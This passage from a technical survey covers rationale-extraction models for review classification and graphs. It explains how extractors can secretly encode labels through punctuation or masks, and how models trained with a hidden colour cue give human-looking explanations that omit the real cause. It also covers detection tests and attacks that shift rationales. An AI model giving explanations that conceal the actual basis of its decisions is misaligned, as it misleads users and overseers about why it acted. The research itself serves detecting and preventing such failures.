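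In the hotel reviews, accuracy can be a poor guide to rationale quality. With three-layer encoders, the plain model and FR both predicted the cleanliness rating with 97.0% accuracy, but the plain model's rationale F1 was 9.4% and FR's was 38.3%. For hotel location, the plain model was more accurate than FR (97.5% against 93.5%), although its F1 was ten points lower. The location test set has only 200 reviews, so the accuracy gap amounts to eight reviews.

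### What FR's theorem proves

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that FR cannot predict labels from uninformative selections. They call a word $t$ uninformative for a text $X$ if

$$P(Y\mid X_s)=P(Y\mid X_s,t)\quad\text{for every subset } X_s \text{ of } X,$$

meaning that adding $t$ never changes the probability of the label $Y$, whatever other words are known. The theorem concerns two rationales $Z$ and $Z'$, taken from different texts, that contain only such words. With $h$ for the shared encoder and $f_p$ for the predictor's final layer, it states that

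$$f_p(h(Z))=f_p(h(Z')).$$

If this holds, the predictor gives the same output for a full stop selected in one review and a comma selected in another, so the extractor can't use the two marks to signal different labels.

The proof assumes that training has reached the best possible solution, so adding an uninformative word to a text does not change the prediction. In the proof, this implies that the extractor's choices among the original words stay the same, which in turn implies that those words' vectors stay the same. In a recurrent network, which reads word by word, the uninformative word must therefore leave the internal state unchanged. A rationale made only of such words has the same effect as a blank input, and all blank inputs get the same prediction.

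Two of these steps don't follow. Different selections can lead to the same prediction. For example, in a review that calls a beer both "gorgeous" and "beautiful", either word supports the same label. The vectors can also differ when the selections are the same, because the extractor's linear layer reduces a vector of hundreds of numbers to a single selection score, and many vectors give the same score. The predictor passes the same vectors through a different layer, so it could still distinguish them.

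The definition is also very strict. If beers that look good tend to feel good in the mouth, a sentence about appearance is weak evidence about palate, so the theorem doesn't cover the first-sentence test. The theorem also doesn't cover codes that use informative words, such as selecting "good" and leaving out "not".

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed idealised models. As a check, they plotted the vectors of a comma and a full stop next to the word "good" in two short invented texts. In both the plain model and FR, the punctuation vectors were closer to the vector for "good" in the extractor's encoder than in the predictor's. This difference is in the direction their argument predicts, but the theorem requires the vectors to be equal.

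### Starting with an extractor that signals the label

Another of their tests starts from a bad extractor. They first trained it to select a review's first word for one label and skip it for the other, stopping once this choice matched the label about 60% to 75% of the time. They then trained the extractor and predictor jointly on palate. When the initial match was weakest, the plain model had 87.2% accuracy and an F1 of 43.9%. When it was strongest, accuracy was 87.6%, but F1 was only 8.8%. FR's F1 stayed above 50% throughout.

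Hu and Yu (2024), in *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability*, made the test harder by keeping the length and fragmentation penalties on while the extractor learned the code. They also tested a remedy, G-RAT, which adds a separate classifier, the guide, that reads the full text with soft attention. Early in training, G-RAT pushes the extractor towards the words the guide weights heavily. Later it relies more on making the predictor's output match the guide's. Random noise in the guide's attention scores makes a positional code harder to pass on. Unlike A2R's second predictor, the guide learns only from its own prediction loss, so the extractor's poor selections cannot affect its training.

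The table gives the palate results in percent.

| Initial accuracy of the code | FR: accuracy | FR: F1 | G-RAT: accuracy | G-RAT: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 55 | 73.3 | 26.5 | 82.2 | 62.1 |
| about 60 | 67.5 | 0.2 | 87.5 | 61.5 |
| about 65 | 85.7 | 0.3 | 83.7 | 59.6 |
| about 70 | 86.9 | 0.4 | 83.9 | 50.4 |
| about 75 | 83.7 | 0.2 | 82.6 | 1.1 |
| about 80 | 83.9 | 0.2 | 86.9 | 0.2 |

FR's most accurate run had an F1 of 0.4%. G-RAT withstood stronger codes but failed at 75%, and its run with the lowest F1 was more accurate than its run with the highest. Anyone who chose between these runs by accuracy could easily pick one that selected almost nothing people considered relevant.

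The appearance results also give reason to be cautious about F1. The plain model's F1 was 69.8% even with an 80% code. A review's first word usually falls inside the passage about appearance, so a code that uses this word would count as agreement with the human highlights.

With normal training, G-RAT's F1 for aroma was 76.6%. It fell to 65.3% without guidance for the extractor and to 69.2% without matched predictions, so both parts of the method helped.

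### A frozen judge and a slower predictor

A simpler guide is a classifier trained before the extractor. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, train a classifier on full texts, freeze it, and use it to evaluate the rationales during joint training. They argue that guides trained alongside the extractor, such as A2R's, can also adapt to poor selections. Freezing the classifier prevents this, but it then has to evaluate fragments unlike the full texts it was trained on.

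They also propose a simple diagnostic, which is to give the trained predictor the full text. On hotel service and cleanliness, the plain model's predictor was about 96% accurate on the rationales but only about 50% accurate on complete reviews, no better than chance. Five versions of the service model with different settings ranked in the same order by accuracy on full reviews as by token F1. The lowest had 50.0% accuracy and an F1 of 26.3%, and the highest had 96.0% and 38.2%. Five models are a small sample, and a predictor may also do badly on full reviews because it was trained only on short extracts.

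An even easier remedy is to train the predictor more slowly, so that it adapts less to the extractor's early mistakes. In the FR paper's experiments on aroma, the plain model did best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the extractor's. *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a method called DR and linked it to the predictor's Lipschitz constant $L_c$, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input.

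Suppose the predictor correctly classifies one rationale from a negative review and one from a positive review, with errors $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$. The distance between the two rationales must then be at least

$$d\ge\frac{1-\epsilon_i-\epsilon_j}{L_c}.$$

With both errors at 0.1, the minimum distance is 0.05 for $L_c=16$ and 0.4 for $L_c=2$. A predictor with a small $L_c$ can therefore separate only rationales that differ a lot. In hotel reviews, human highlights from positive and negative reviews were further apart on average than random selections. The theorem assumes that, beyond some distance, two rationales are probably both informative. A code made from two irrelevant but very different words would break this assumption.

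To test the link, the researchers limited the constant directly with spectral normalisation. F1 rose on all three beer aspects (from 73.2% to 76.7% for appearance), but accuracy fell on all three, by more than five points for palate. They prefer unequal learning rates partly because a fixed limit restricts what the predictor can learn.

### Pretrained language models made it worse

Most of these experiments used small recurrent networks called GRUs. In 2025, *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* reported that pretrained models such as BERT selected worse evidence than GRUs, even though they should represent text better. The table gives token F1 for aroma, in percent.

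| Encoder | Plain | FR | G-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, one layer | 41.8 | 50.2 | 52.9 |
| GRU, three layers | 44.9 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| BERT | 32.0 | 39.5 | 38.4 |

All the models used reviews of at most 120 tokens. With all three methods, BERT scored 13 to 18 points lower than the three-layer GRU. Some of this gap may come from differences in tuning, because the BERT results came from an earlier paper, while the researchers trained the GRU models themselves. BERT's weakness was barely visible in its accuracy. On appearance, the plain BERT model was 91.5% accurate but had an F1 of only 25.2%.

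The researchers also counted outright failures, which were reviews where the prediction was correct, the selection covered at most 20% of the human highlight, and at least a given share of the selected words were punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles or conjunctions. The plain BERT model failed on 47.7% of the aroma test reviews when that share was set at 30%, and on 12.4% when it was set at 50%. The 12.4% figure is more convincing because such words are common in ordinary English. For example, three of the five words in "the smell of the beer" are articles or prepositions.

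The paper attributes the problem to the way pretrained models blend information between words. In six such models, the variation between word vectors was much lower in the final layer than in the earlier ones. This variation also falls if all the vectors become shorter, so the drop doesn't prove that the words are harder to distinguish.

The remedy, PLMR, divides the pretrained model in two. In the main experiments, the first seven of BERT's twelve layers select the rationale and the other five predict the label. The last two of the seven selection layers remove words in stages. The predictor also trains on the full text, and an extra loss term penalizes rationales that predict the label less well than the full text does. With 10% of the words selected, F1 for aroma rose from 32.0% to 64.0%, while accuracy rose only from 84.0% to 85.5%. Without the full-text training and the extra term, F1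 was still 59.5%, so most of the gain came from the changes to the extractor.

F1 was highest when the extractor had seven layers, which the researchers take as support for their explanation. But every layer added to the extractor is one fewer for the predictor, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a larger extractor from that of a smaller predictor. The design may also weaken the guarantee that unselected words don't affect the prediction. If the predictor's layers receive the extractor's vectors for the selected words, those vectors contain information from the rest of the review, and token F1 doesn't measure this.

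## Random selections that still train an accurate predictor

A predictor can also become accurate on words that the extractor selected without regard to the label. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues removed the prediction loss from the extractor's training and kept only the penalties on length and fragmentation. With no training signal from the label, the extractor selected about 10% of each beer review. A predictor trained on these selections still reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to the accuracy of a classifier trained on full texts.

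### Checking the scraps with a full-text classifier

The label was whether the reviewer liked the beer's aroma. The training set has 15,169 reviews of each class, averaging 144 words, so the predictor received about 14 words per review. The researchers gave these words to the full-text classifier to measure how much sentiment they contained. It was right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

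The 58% may understate the evidence in the fragments, because the classifier was trained on complete reviews. When Yu and colleagues trained a predictor on a random tenth of each review, its accuracy on appearance was 65.7%, still far below 95%.

Memorisation probably explains most of the difference. One review printed in the paper mentions plantains, pineapple rind and cilantro. Few other beer reviews contain that combination, so a network can memorise its positive label without learning anything about beer. Memorised combinations don't help with new reviews, and the predictor did generalise poorly to the validation set. About 75% of the aroma reviews in that set are positive, so always answering "positive" would be about 75% accurate.

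### How selection creates a correlation

Liu and colleagues see the experiment as a symptom of a more general problem. They call a pattern $T$ trivial if it is independent of the label $Y$ in the data, so that $P(Y\mid T)=P(Y)$. Full stops are an example if they are equally common in positive and negative reviews. But the predictor sees only the full stops that a particular extractor $g$ has selected. With $Z$ for the selected pattern, it learns $P(Y\mid Z=t,\,g)$, and

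$$P(Y\mid T=t)=P(Y)\quad\text{does not imply}\quad P(Y\mid Z=t,\,g)=P(Y).$$

Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, each containing both a full stop and a comma, and the extractor selects one of the two marks from each review.

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain a full stop | 100 | 100 | .50 |
| Extractor selects a full stop | 80 | 30 | .73 |
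| Extractor selects a comma | 20 | 70 | .22 |

The predictor is most accurate when it predicts "positive" for a full stop and "negative" for a comma, which is right for 150 of the 200 reviews. The marks provide no information about the label in the full texts, but they provide about 0.19 bits out of a possible 1 in the selections.

Joint training then strengthens the correlation. Once the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the extractor can lower the loss by selecting full stops in more of the positive reviews and commas in more of the negative ones. If the extractor can distinguish the two classes using the full text, the predictor's accuracy can rise to 100%.

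The plain model selected only a full stop as its rationale for a positive review, which fits this account. The review describes the beer's appearance as murky and semi-opaque with a low head, so it contains little to justify a positive label. But a single hand-picked example cannot show that the full stop was a code. That would require knowing how often the extractor selected a full stop in negative reviews.

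The experiment with random fragments is also weaker evidence for this mechanism than the paper suggests. An extractor that ignores the label selects full stops equally often in both classes, apart from chance. With 15,169 reviews per class and an even choice between two marks, the classes would typically differ by about half a percentage point, which is far too little to help the predictor. Its 95% accuracy must come from many rare fragments, each appearing in only a few reviews.

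### Memorised fragments and learned codes

Unlike a random extractor, one trained on the prediction loss can predict a new review's label and select the mark that matches it. This code works on held-out reviews as well as on training reviews, as long as the extractor classifies them correctly, so good validation accuracy rules out pure memorisation but not a code.

The full-text classifier can reveal both problems because it never learned the code the extractor uses to signal the label. The results need to be split by class, because a classifier given only a full stop returns some default answer, and a default of "positive" would be 75% accurate on the aroma validation set.

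### A2I: searching for selections that flip the predictor

Liu and colleagues' remedy is A2I, short for attack to inspection and instruction. It adds a second extractor, the attacker, which looks for words in a review that make the predictor give the wrong label. With $f_g$, $f_a$ and $f_p$ for the extractor, attacker and predictor, and $H_c$ for cross-entropy, the objectives for two classes are

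$$\text{attacker: } H_c\big(1-Y,\;f_p(f_a(X))\big),$$

$$\text{extractor and predictor: } H_c\big(Y,\;f_p(f_g(X))\big),\qquad \text{predictor only: } H_c\big([0.5,0.5],\;f_p(f_a(X))\big).$$

The last term teaches the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative. Training alternates between the attacker and the other two networks.

In the punctuation example, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review, and the predictor will output "positive". Real evidence is harder to copy, because if the predictor relies on "gorgeous", the attacker needs a negative review that contains the word. The researchers penalize the attacker for long selections but not for fragmented ones, because they expect uninformative patterns to be scattered.

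Some negative reviews do contain praise, so A2I might teach the predictor to ignore real evidence too. Let $P_1$ be the share of positive reviews in which the extractor selects a given pattern, and $P_2$ the share of negative reviews in which the attacker selects it. With equally common classes, the predictor's best probability of "positive" for that pattern is

$$1-\frac{P_2}{2(P_1+P_2)}.$$

This is at least .75 whenever $P_1\ge P_2$, so the predictor still treats praise as positive.

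But the same formula applies to a code. If the extractor selects a full stop in every positive review and the attacker selects one in every negative review, the best probability is .75, so the prediction is still "positive" and the code still works. The prediction loss is $-\ln .75$, or about .29, per positive review. By comparison, if "gorgeous" has $P_1=.60$ and $P_2=.06$, the best probability is about .95 and the loss is only about .05. Under A2I, selecting real evidence therefore gives a lower loss, but the extractor still has to find that evidence during training.

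### Attack success and agreement with highlights

Liu and colleagues measured how often the attacker flipped the predictor's answer on the beer data. The attacker succeeded far more often against the plain model than against the model with A2I, where it succeeded around 50% of the time. They interpret this rate as random guessing on neutral words.

The average success rate could hide a difference between classes. If the predictor answered "positive" to every neutral selection, the attacker would succeed on all the negative reviews and none of the positive ones, so the average on a balanced set would also be 50%. A high success rate doesn't prove that the plain model used codes, either. A reviewer who hated a beer's appearance may have loved its taste, and the attacker can select that praise. The paper argues that A2I also helps in this case, by teaching the predictor to ignore the wrong aspect.

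The table gives agreement as F1, in percent, on six sets of reviews and two sets of graphs. On the graphs, the extractor selects nodes instead of words. FR is the model whose extractor and predictor share an encoder. The extractors selected about 10% of each review and, on the graphs, about as many nodes as the true rationale contains.

| Data | Plain | Plain with A2I | FR | FR with A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
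| Beer appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Hotel location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |
| BA2Motifs (graphs) | 36.4 | 40.0 | 39.6 | 42.3 |
| GOODMotif (graphs) | 43.2 | 44.6 | 44.3 | 46.1 |

A2I improved every score, and also did so on the beer reviews with 20% and 30% of the words selected. But each text result comes from a single seed. The graph results average five seeds, and their gains of 1.4 to 3.6 points are no larger than the typical variation between runs.

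The beer scores also depend almost entirely on positive reviews. Of the 936 reviews annotated for appearance, 923 are positive and 13 are negative, and the sets for aroma and palate are almost as lopsided. An extractor that selected good evidence in positive reviews and a comma in every negative one would lose very little F1, even though the comma would be a code for "negative".

### Replacing the prediction loss with a measure of input use

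The usual training loss stands in for mutual information, the amount by which the rationale reduces uncertainty about the label. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, split the loss into two parts:

$$H_c(Y,\hat Y\mid Z)=H(Y\mid Z)+D_{KL}\big(P(Y\mid Z)\,\|\,P(\hat Y\mid Z)\big).$$

The loss combines the uncertainty that remains once the rationale is known with the predictor's error in estimating the label's probabilities from that rationale. A good rationale can therefore have a high loss, as happens in interlocking. The researchers found that training the predictor on completely random selections, with the aim of making it equally good at all selections, made it ineffective because the selections contained too little signal. They instead add small random changes to the extractor's selections.

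*Breaking Free from MMI* removes the prediction loss from the extractor's training. It addresses a different problem, which is that the loss barely rewards the extractor for completing a rationale. In a restaurant review, "The food is very delicious" already determines the label, so adding "I like it very much" barely lowers the loss. To test this, the researchers replaced some of the human-highlighted words in beer reviews with random words from the same review. Once more than about 60% of the words were highlighted ones, a trained predictor's loss fell only slowly as that share increased.

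Their method, N2R, rewards the extractor for selections that produce a large response in the predictor's encoder:

$$\text{extractor: } \min\; -\log\|\mathrm{Enc}(Z)\|_2,\qquad \text{predictor: } \min\; H_c(Y,\hat Y\mid Z),$$

where $\mathrm{Enc}(Z)$ is the vector that the encoder computes from the rationale. The reasoning is that a trained network responds strongly to features it has learned to use, while unfamiliar input produces a vector close to zero. In the highlight test, the length of this vector grew faster as the share of genuine words rose.

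The paper compares N2R with A2I using about 15% of the words and five seeds. The table gives mean token F1 in percent, with the standard deviation in brackets for the first three methods.

| Data | Plain | A2I | N2R | N2R plus prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 (2.1) | 67.1 (1.3) | 72.7 (2.1) | 75.2 |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 (10.4) | 67.6 (2.5) | 68.7 (1.1) | 71.3 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 (1.4) | 47.1 (1.5) | 48.6 (0.6) | 49.5 |
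| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 (0.8) | 36.5 (0.7) | 39.8 (0.6) | 40.4 |

Here A2I improves on the plain model by only 0.3 to 1.8 points, much less than in its own paper, where the hotel service score rose by 13.6. The different selection length may explain some of this gap, but the single seed is an obvious possible cause. A2I's clearest effect in the table is to reduce the spread for aroma from 10.4 to 2.5, so it may mainly prevent occasional bad runs.

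The researchers designed N2R for a different purpose, but it should also weaken the incentive to use a code, because the size of the encoder's response does not depend directly on the label. If the encoder responds strongly to full stops, the extractor is rewarded for selecting them in both positive and negative reviews, so selecting them no longer correlates with the label. The combined version scores best but brings back the prediction loss, and with it the incentive to signal the label. Agreement with human highlights cannot show whether either version avoids codes.

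### Shortcuts already in the data

A shortcut in the data is a pattern $T$ that predicts the label before any extractor has selected anything, so $P(Y\mid T)\ne P(Y)$ in the full texts. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a film review saying the film "received a lukewarm response". The phrase often occurs in negative reviews, but it reports other people's opinions. Liu and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by using the beer reviews that Lei and colleagues had filtered to reduce the correlation between aspects.

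The full-text classifier cannot expose this kind of shortcut, because it has probably learned the shortcut too. The table shows the expected results for each kind of selection.

| What the predictor uses | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new texts | Full-text classifier on the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised fragments | high | near chance | near chance |
| Code added by the extractor | high | high | near chance |
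| Shortcut in the data | high | high until the correlation changes | high |
| Real evidence | high | high | high |

In the film-review experiment of *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang and colleagues added a comma or full stop that usually matched the label in training but matched it in only 10% or 30% of the test cases. The plain model selected the added mark in 78% of the test reviews and was 72.3% accurate. Using the mark alone would have given about 20% accuracy, so the predictor must also have used real evidence.

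Their remedy, InvRat, needs training data from at least two groups in which the shortcut differs in strength. One predictor receives only the rationale, while another also receives the text's group. If the second predictor does better, the rationale probably contains a shortcut, and training penalizes the extractor. InvRat never selected the added marks, and its accuracy was 87.1%. On beer reviews with strongly correlated aspects, it raised token F1 for appearance from 12.3% to 53.5% with twenty words selected.

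Yue and colleagues use human highlights instead of groups. They train an ordinary extractor, compare its selections with the highlights in a quarter of the training data, and treat any run of three or more selected words outside the highlights as a shortcut. As in A2I, the predictor then learns to assign every class the same probability when given these words. Token F1 on the fact-checking dataset FEVER was 46.6%, compared with 40.7% for a similar model that did not use the shortcuts. The three-word rule would miss a single full stop, as well as any code inside the highlights.

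*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces MCD, which changes the criterion to look for a rationale that, once known, leaves the rest of the text with no further information about the label. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, MCD raised token F1 from 25.4% to 44.6% on FEVER, but only from 28.1% to 29.1% on film reviews. A selection that perfectly encoded the label would also meet this criterion, since the rest of the text adds nothing once the label is known. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a criterion that treats shortcuts as plain noise, and reports gains in agreement of up to 10.4% over other recent methods.

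*UNMASK* (2026) has a language model propose surface patterns that recur in a dataset but are not logically necessary for the task. Each pattern comes with a short program that returns true or false for any text. Running the same program on the full texts and on the rationales would show whether a correlation is already in the data, as with a shortcut, or arises in the selection, as with a code. In the punctuation example, every full review contains a full stop, but among the rationales, 80% of the positive ones and 30% of the negative ones do.

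## Sensible-looking words chosen after a hidden decision

A full-text classifier can detect a rationale made of punctuation, because it finds no evidence in punctuation, but it can't detect one whose words fit the label but had no influence on the decision. Zheng and colleagues describe a model designed to produce such rationales.

A black-box classifier reads the whole text and decides whether it is positive or negative. The extractor then selects the three most positive words if the decision was positive, or the three most negative if it was negative. It ranks words by how close their vectors are to fixed lists of positive and negative words. A predictor learns to reproduce the classifier's decision from those three words.

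An invented beer review reads "lovely golden colour and gorgeous foam but a dull smell and a sour, harsh taste". If the black box classifies the review as positive, the rationale is "lovely", "golden" and "gorgeous", and if it classifies it as negative, the rationale is "dull", "sour" and "harsh". Most people would find either rationale convincing. But the rationale would look the same even if the black box had relied on the review's length or the brewery's name. It would also look just as good if the classification were wrong, since most long reviews contain a few words of each kind.

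Anyone who knew how this model worked could reject its explanations. But one could hide the first decision by training a single network to imitate the black box and the word picker together. The result would look like an ordinary extractor followed by an ordinary predictor. Zheng and colleagues argue that joint training could produce the same behaviour without anyone designing it, because a flexible extractor can learn to classify the text it reads. Their model is a thought experiment, so it shows that this failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

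### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

Two years earlier, Jacovi and Goldberg had described two failures of this kind in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. In the first, which they call a Trojan explanation, the rationale carries information in a form that its reader would not expect. For example, the label may be encoded in the mask or in arbitrary tokens such as punctuation marks or capital letters.

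A Trojan can also use a default class. For example, the extractor might select real criticism from negative reviews and random words from positive ones. The predictor can then label a review "positive" whenever it finds no criticism, so only the negative reviews get meaningful explanations.

The definition depends on what readers expect, so the number of possible Trojans is unlimited, and nobody can train a model to avoid them all. The usual definition of faithfulness doesn't exclude them either, because the predictor received only the selected words.

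In the second failure, the dominant selector, the extractor (also called the selector) bases its decision on one span of text but passes a different span to the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model wrongly classifies it as negative. In their example, "Iran" is more strongly correlated with negative reviews than "disappointed" is, because people also write "not disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. But the extractor has learned to imitate human highlights, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason, so it selects "disappointed".

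An example with invented numbers shows why the predictor learns to rely on these selections. Suppose 100 reviews contain "disappointed", of which 60 are negative and 40 positive. The word alone then indicates a negative review 60% of the time. Now suppose the extractor classifies each review from its full text, with 90% accuracy in both classes, and selects "disappointed" only in reviews it classifies as negative. It selects the word in 54 negative reviews and 4 positive ones. When the predictor receives "disappointed", the review is therefore negative 93% of the time, and the increase from 60% comes from words that the extractor used but did not select.

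This is harder to detect than a code made of punctuation, because "disappointed" is a sensible reason for a negative label. A user would conclude that the model had simply given too much weight to one word, and would not suspect that it had penalised the film for being about Iran.

In another of their examples, a long product review praises a plastic book holder as sturdy but complains about its price and its clamps. One fictional model selects only the word "nice", and another selects enough text to summarise the review. Both predict "positive". Suppose the seller challenges the decision, claiming that sturdiness played no part in it. The word "nice" gives no way to check this. The summary seems to, but the extractor may also have made its decision before selecting that text, so the user can't be sure in either case.

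### Predicting the decision from the mask alone

Jacovi and Goldberg checked whether trained extractors leave such signals by training a recurrent network to predict the model's decision from the mask alone. They tested three extractors: Lei and colleagues' model, HardKuma, and FRESH, which trains its extractor and predictor separately. The table gives accuracy in percent, with blank cells where training did not converge.

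| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| IMDB film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | | 54.2 |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | | 58.4 |
| AG News (four topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference (three classes) | 33.3 | 33.5 | | 38.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 5.0 | | 9.5 | 11.1 |

For Lei and colleagues' model on IMDB, the mask alone, without the review's words, revealed the decision 69.1% of the time. FRESH's masks usually revealed less, but on the electronics reviews they revealed almost as much, so separate training does not entirely remove the signal.

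In a second test, a small neural network made a prediction from ten counts for each rationale: commas, full stops, dashes, brackets, a few other symbols, capital letters and selected tokens. For comparison, the researchers made the same prediction from the same counts over the full text.

| Dataset | Full text | Lei and colleagues | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 51.2 | 57.8 | | 52.5 |
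| Electronics reviews | 56.4 | 60.4 | | 57.7 |
| AG News | 41.4 | 46.8 | 47.7 | 43.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 8.9 | | 9.7 | 12.5 |

For every extractor, these counts predicted the decision better when taken from the selected words than from the full text, but by at most 6.6 points. The full-text column also shows that chance is too low a baseline for the mask test. On AG News, punctuation, capitals and length in the full text gave 41.4%, about the same as the masks. A mask has one entry per word, so it reveals the text's length, which alone may explain some of the mask's success. The IMDB result is more convincing because counts from the full IMDB reviews were almost useless.

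Even the IMDB result shows only that the mask contains a signal the predictor could use. Selecting real evidence can also produce a mask that depends on the label, for instance if praise tends to come before criticism, and the predictor may still rely entirely on what the words mean. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that their result doesn't prove that the predictor uses the signal, and say only that nothing guarantees it doesn't. To show that it does, one would have to change the words while keeping the mask, or change the mask while keeping the words, and see whether the prediction changes.

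A result near chance would not show that an extractor is free of this problem either. The recurrent network may miss a complicated pattern in the mask, and a dominant selector can signal the label without one. In the Iran example, the selected word itself points to the label, so the mask could look entirely random.

### Hidden decisions in graph models

An experiment on graphs avoids this uncertainty because the selected parts are uninformative by design. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies graph neural networks, which classify sets of connected nodes. These networks have the same two parts as a rationale extractor but select nodes instead of words. In one task, the model must decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Each graph also contains exactly one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant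 to the answer.

The researchers trained the models normally, with settings that favoured small explanations. Two of the three architectures reached at least 98% accuracy while producing explanations made of the green and violet nodes. Every graph contains both nodes, so the predictor could only have got the answer from them if the extractor had first compared the numbers of red and blue nodes and signalled the result through its selection.

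This did not happen everywhere. On short texts turned into graphs, one model selected mostly punctuation and very common words and reached 82.5% accuracy, while another consistently selected emotional words and reached 83.0%. Azzolin and colleagues point out that practitioners cannot control which of these outcomes training produces.

They also built models that give convincing explanations for decisions made on a hidden basis. They turned images of handwritten digits into graphs, with each node standing for a small patch of the image, and coloured two corner patches so that the colour revealed the digit. They trained two models to classify the digits while selecting only the patches in and around the digit, as a person would.

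The two models' explanations matched the human ones with F1 scores of 99.3% and 99.1%, and their accuracy was about 100%. When the researchers gave the corner patches the colour of a different digit, accuracy fell to 0.1% for one model and 3.4% for the other. Blacking out the digit reduced accuracy to about 9%, roughly chance for ten digits, so the models needed the digit as well. But the explanations never included the colour, even though changing it could change the decision. If the colour stood for a protected attribute such as ethnicity, a user who saw only the explanations would have no reason to suspect its influence.

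This result shows that the selected words can match human highlights almost perfectly even when a hidden cue determines the prediction. The researchers forced this behavior with an extra training loss, so the result doesn't show how often it happens by accident.

To detect such cues, Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test, or EST. It keeps the explanation, deletes random parts of everything else, and runs the whole model again, including the extractor. With $G$ for the graph, $R$ for the explanation, $e$ for the extractor, $g$ for the predictor and $d$ for a distance between predictions, the score is

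$$\text{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\,g(e(G'))\big).$$

A high score means that some deletion outside the explanation changed the prediction. In the Iran example, this would mean keeping "disappointed", deleting "Iran", and checking whether the prediction changes. With 50 random deletions per image, EST rejected 51% and 54% of the explanations that hid the colour cue. An older test that deletes only the connections between nodes rejected 0% and 16%, because it leaves the coloured patches in place. EST can also reject a faithful explanation if the prediction changes only because the partly deleted graph is unusual. It cannot detect irrelevant parts that an extractor has added to a complete set of real evidence.

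### Small word changes that move the rationale

Zheng and colleagues asked whether people could understand how extractors choose words. They trained HardKuma and the model from Lei and colleagues on film-review sentences with five sentiment classes. Then they replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a word of similar meaning, such as "solid" for "strong". To choose each replacement, they used BERT to generate 30 words that would fit the sentence and took the highest-ranked one that also appeared in a dictionary of synonyms.

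Five graduate students checked 100 of these replacements. They judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged, and that the original rationale would still support the prediction in all 91. When a replacement did not change the model's prediction, HardKuma's rationale changed in 33.5% of cases, and the rationale from Lei and colleagues' model changed in 22.6%.

Most changes added a single word to the rationale or removed one. For Lei and colleagues' model, 78.3% of the changes were at the replaced word itself, which could simply mean that the extractor treats "solid" as weaker praise than "strong". That explanation fits HardKuma less well, because over 70% of its changes affected other words, often five or more positions away, even though it was the more accurate model (47.3% against 43.3%). The researchers counted any HardKuma weight above zero as a selection, which may explain part of the difference,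 since a tiny change in weight could register as a change in the rationale.

Unstable rationales don't show that a decision came first. If several words are about equally good evidence, an extractor that selects words before any decision is made may still switch between them after a small change in the text. Stable rationales don't rule out an earlier decision either. In the thought experiment with three positive or negative words, the extractor ranks words using fixed lists, so its rationale would hardly change as long as the black box's decision stayed the same. It would probably pass this test while revealing nothing about how the black box reached that decision.

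The researchers also ran a user study with graduate students who knew machine learning. After seeing ten examples of a model's selections before and after a word change, the students answered 20 questions. Each question showed two possible pairs of rationales, and the students had to identify the real one. They got 45 of 80 answers right, compared with an average of 40 for guessing.

Someone guessing would get 45 or more right about 16% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for participants' accuracy runs from about 45% to 67%, so the result is consistent with both no understanding and some. The task was also difficult, since a person might know that an extractor favours strong adjectives and still be unable to predict whether it will drop a particular word. One participant's explanation mentioned "lots of guessing".

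### Attacks that change the rationale but not the prediction

The word replacements in this study were harmless and not meant to cause trouble. Deliberate attacks have much larger effects. Early attacks targeted predictions. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) inserted misleading sentences such as "The tea looks horrible" into positive beer reviews to test whether an extractor would leave them out and so protect the predictor. It often did. Under the strongest attack, many extractor models lost less than 10% in task performance, while full-text models lost 11 to 27%. However, models trained on human highlights lost 4 to 10 points more accuracy than those trained without them.

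Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, designed an attack that moves the rationale and leaves the prediction alone. It inserts the same 25 tokens, in five groups, into every text of a dataset. To find these tokens $a$, the attacker solves

$$\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_z(m_{\text{adv}},m^*)-\beta\,D_y(\hat y_{\text{adv}},\hat y_x)\big].$$

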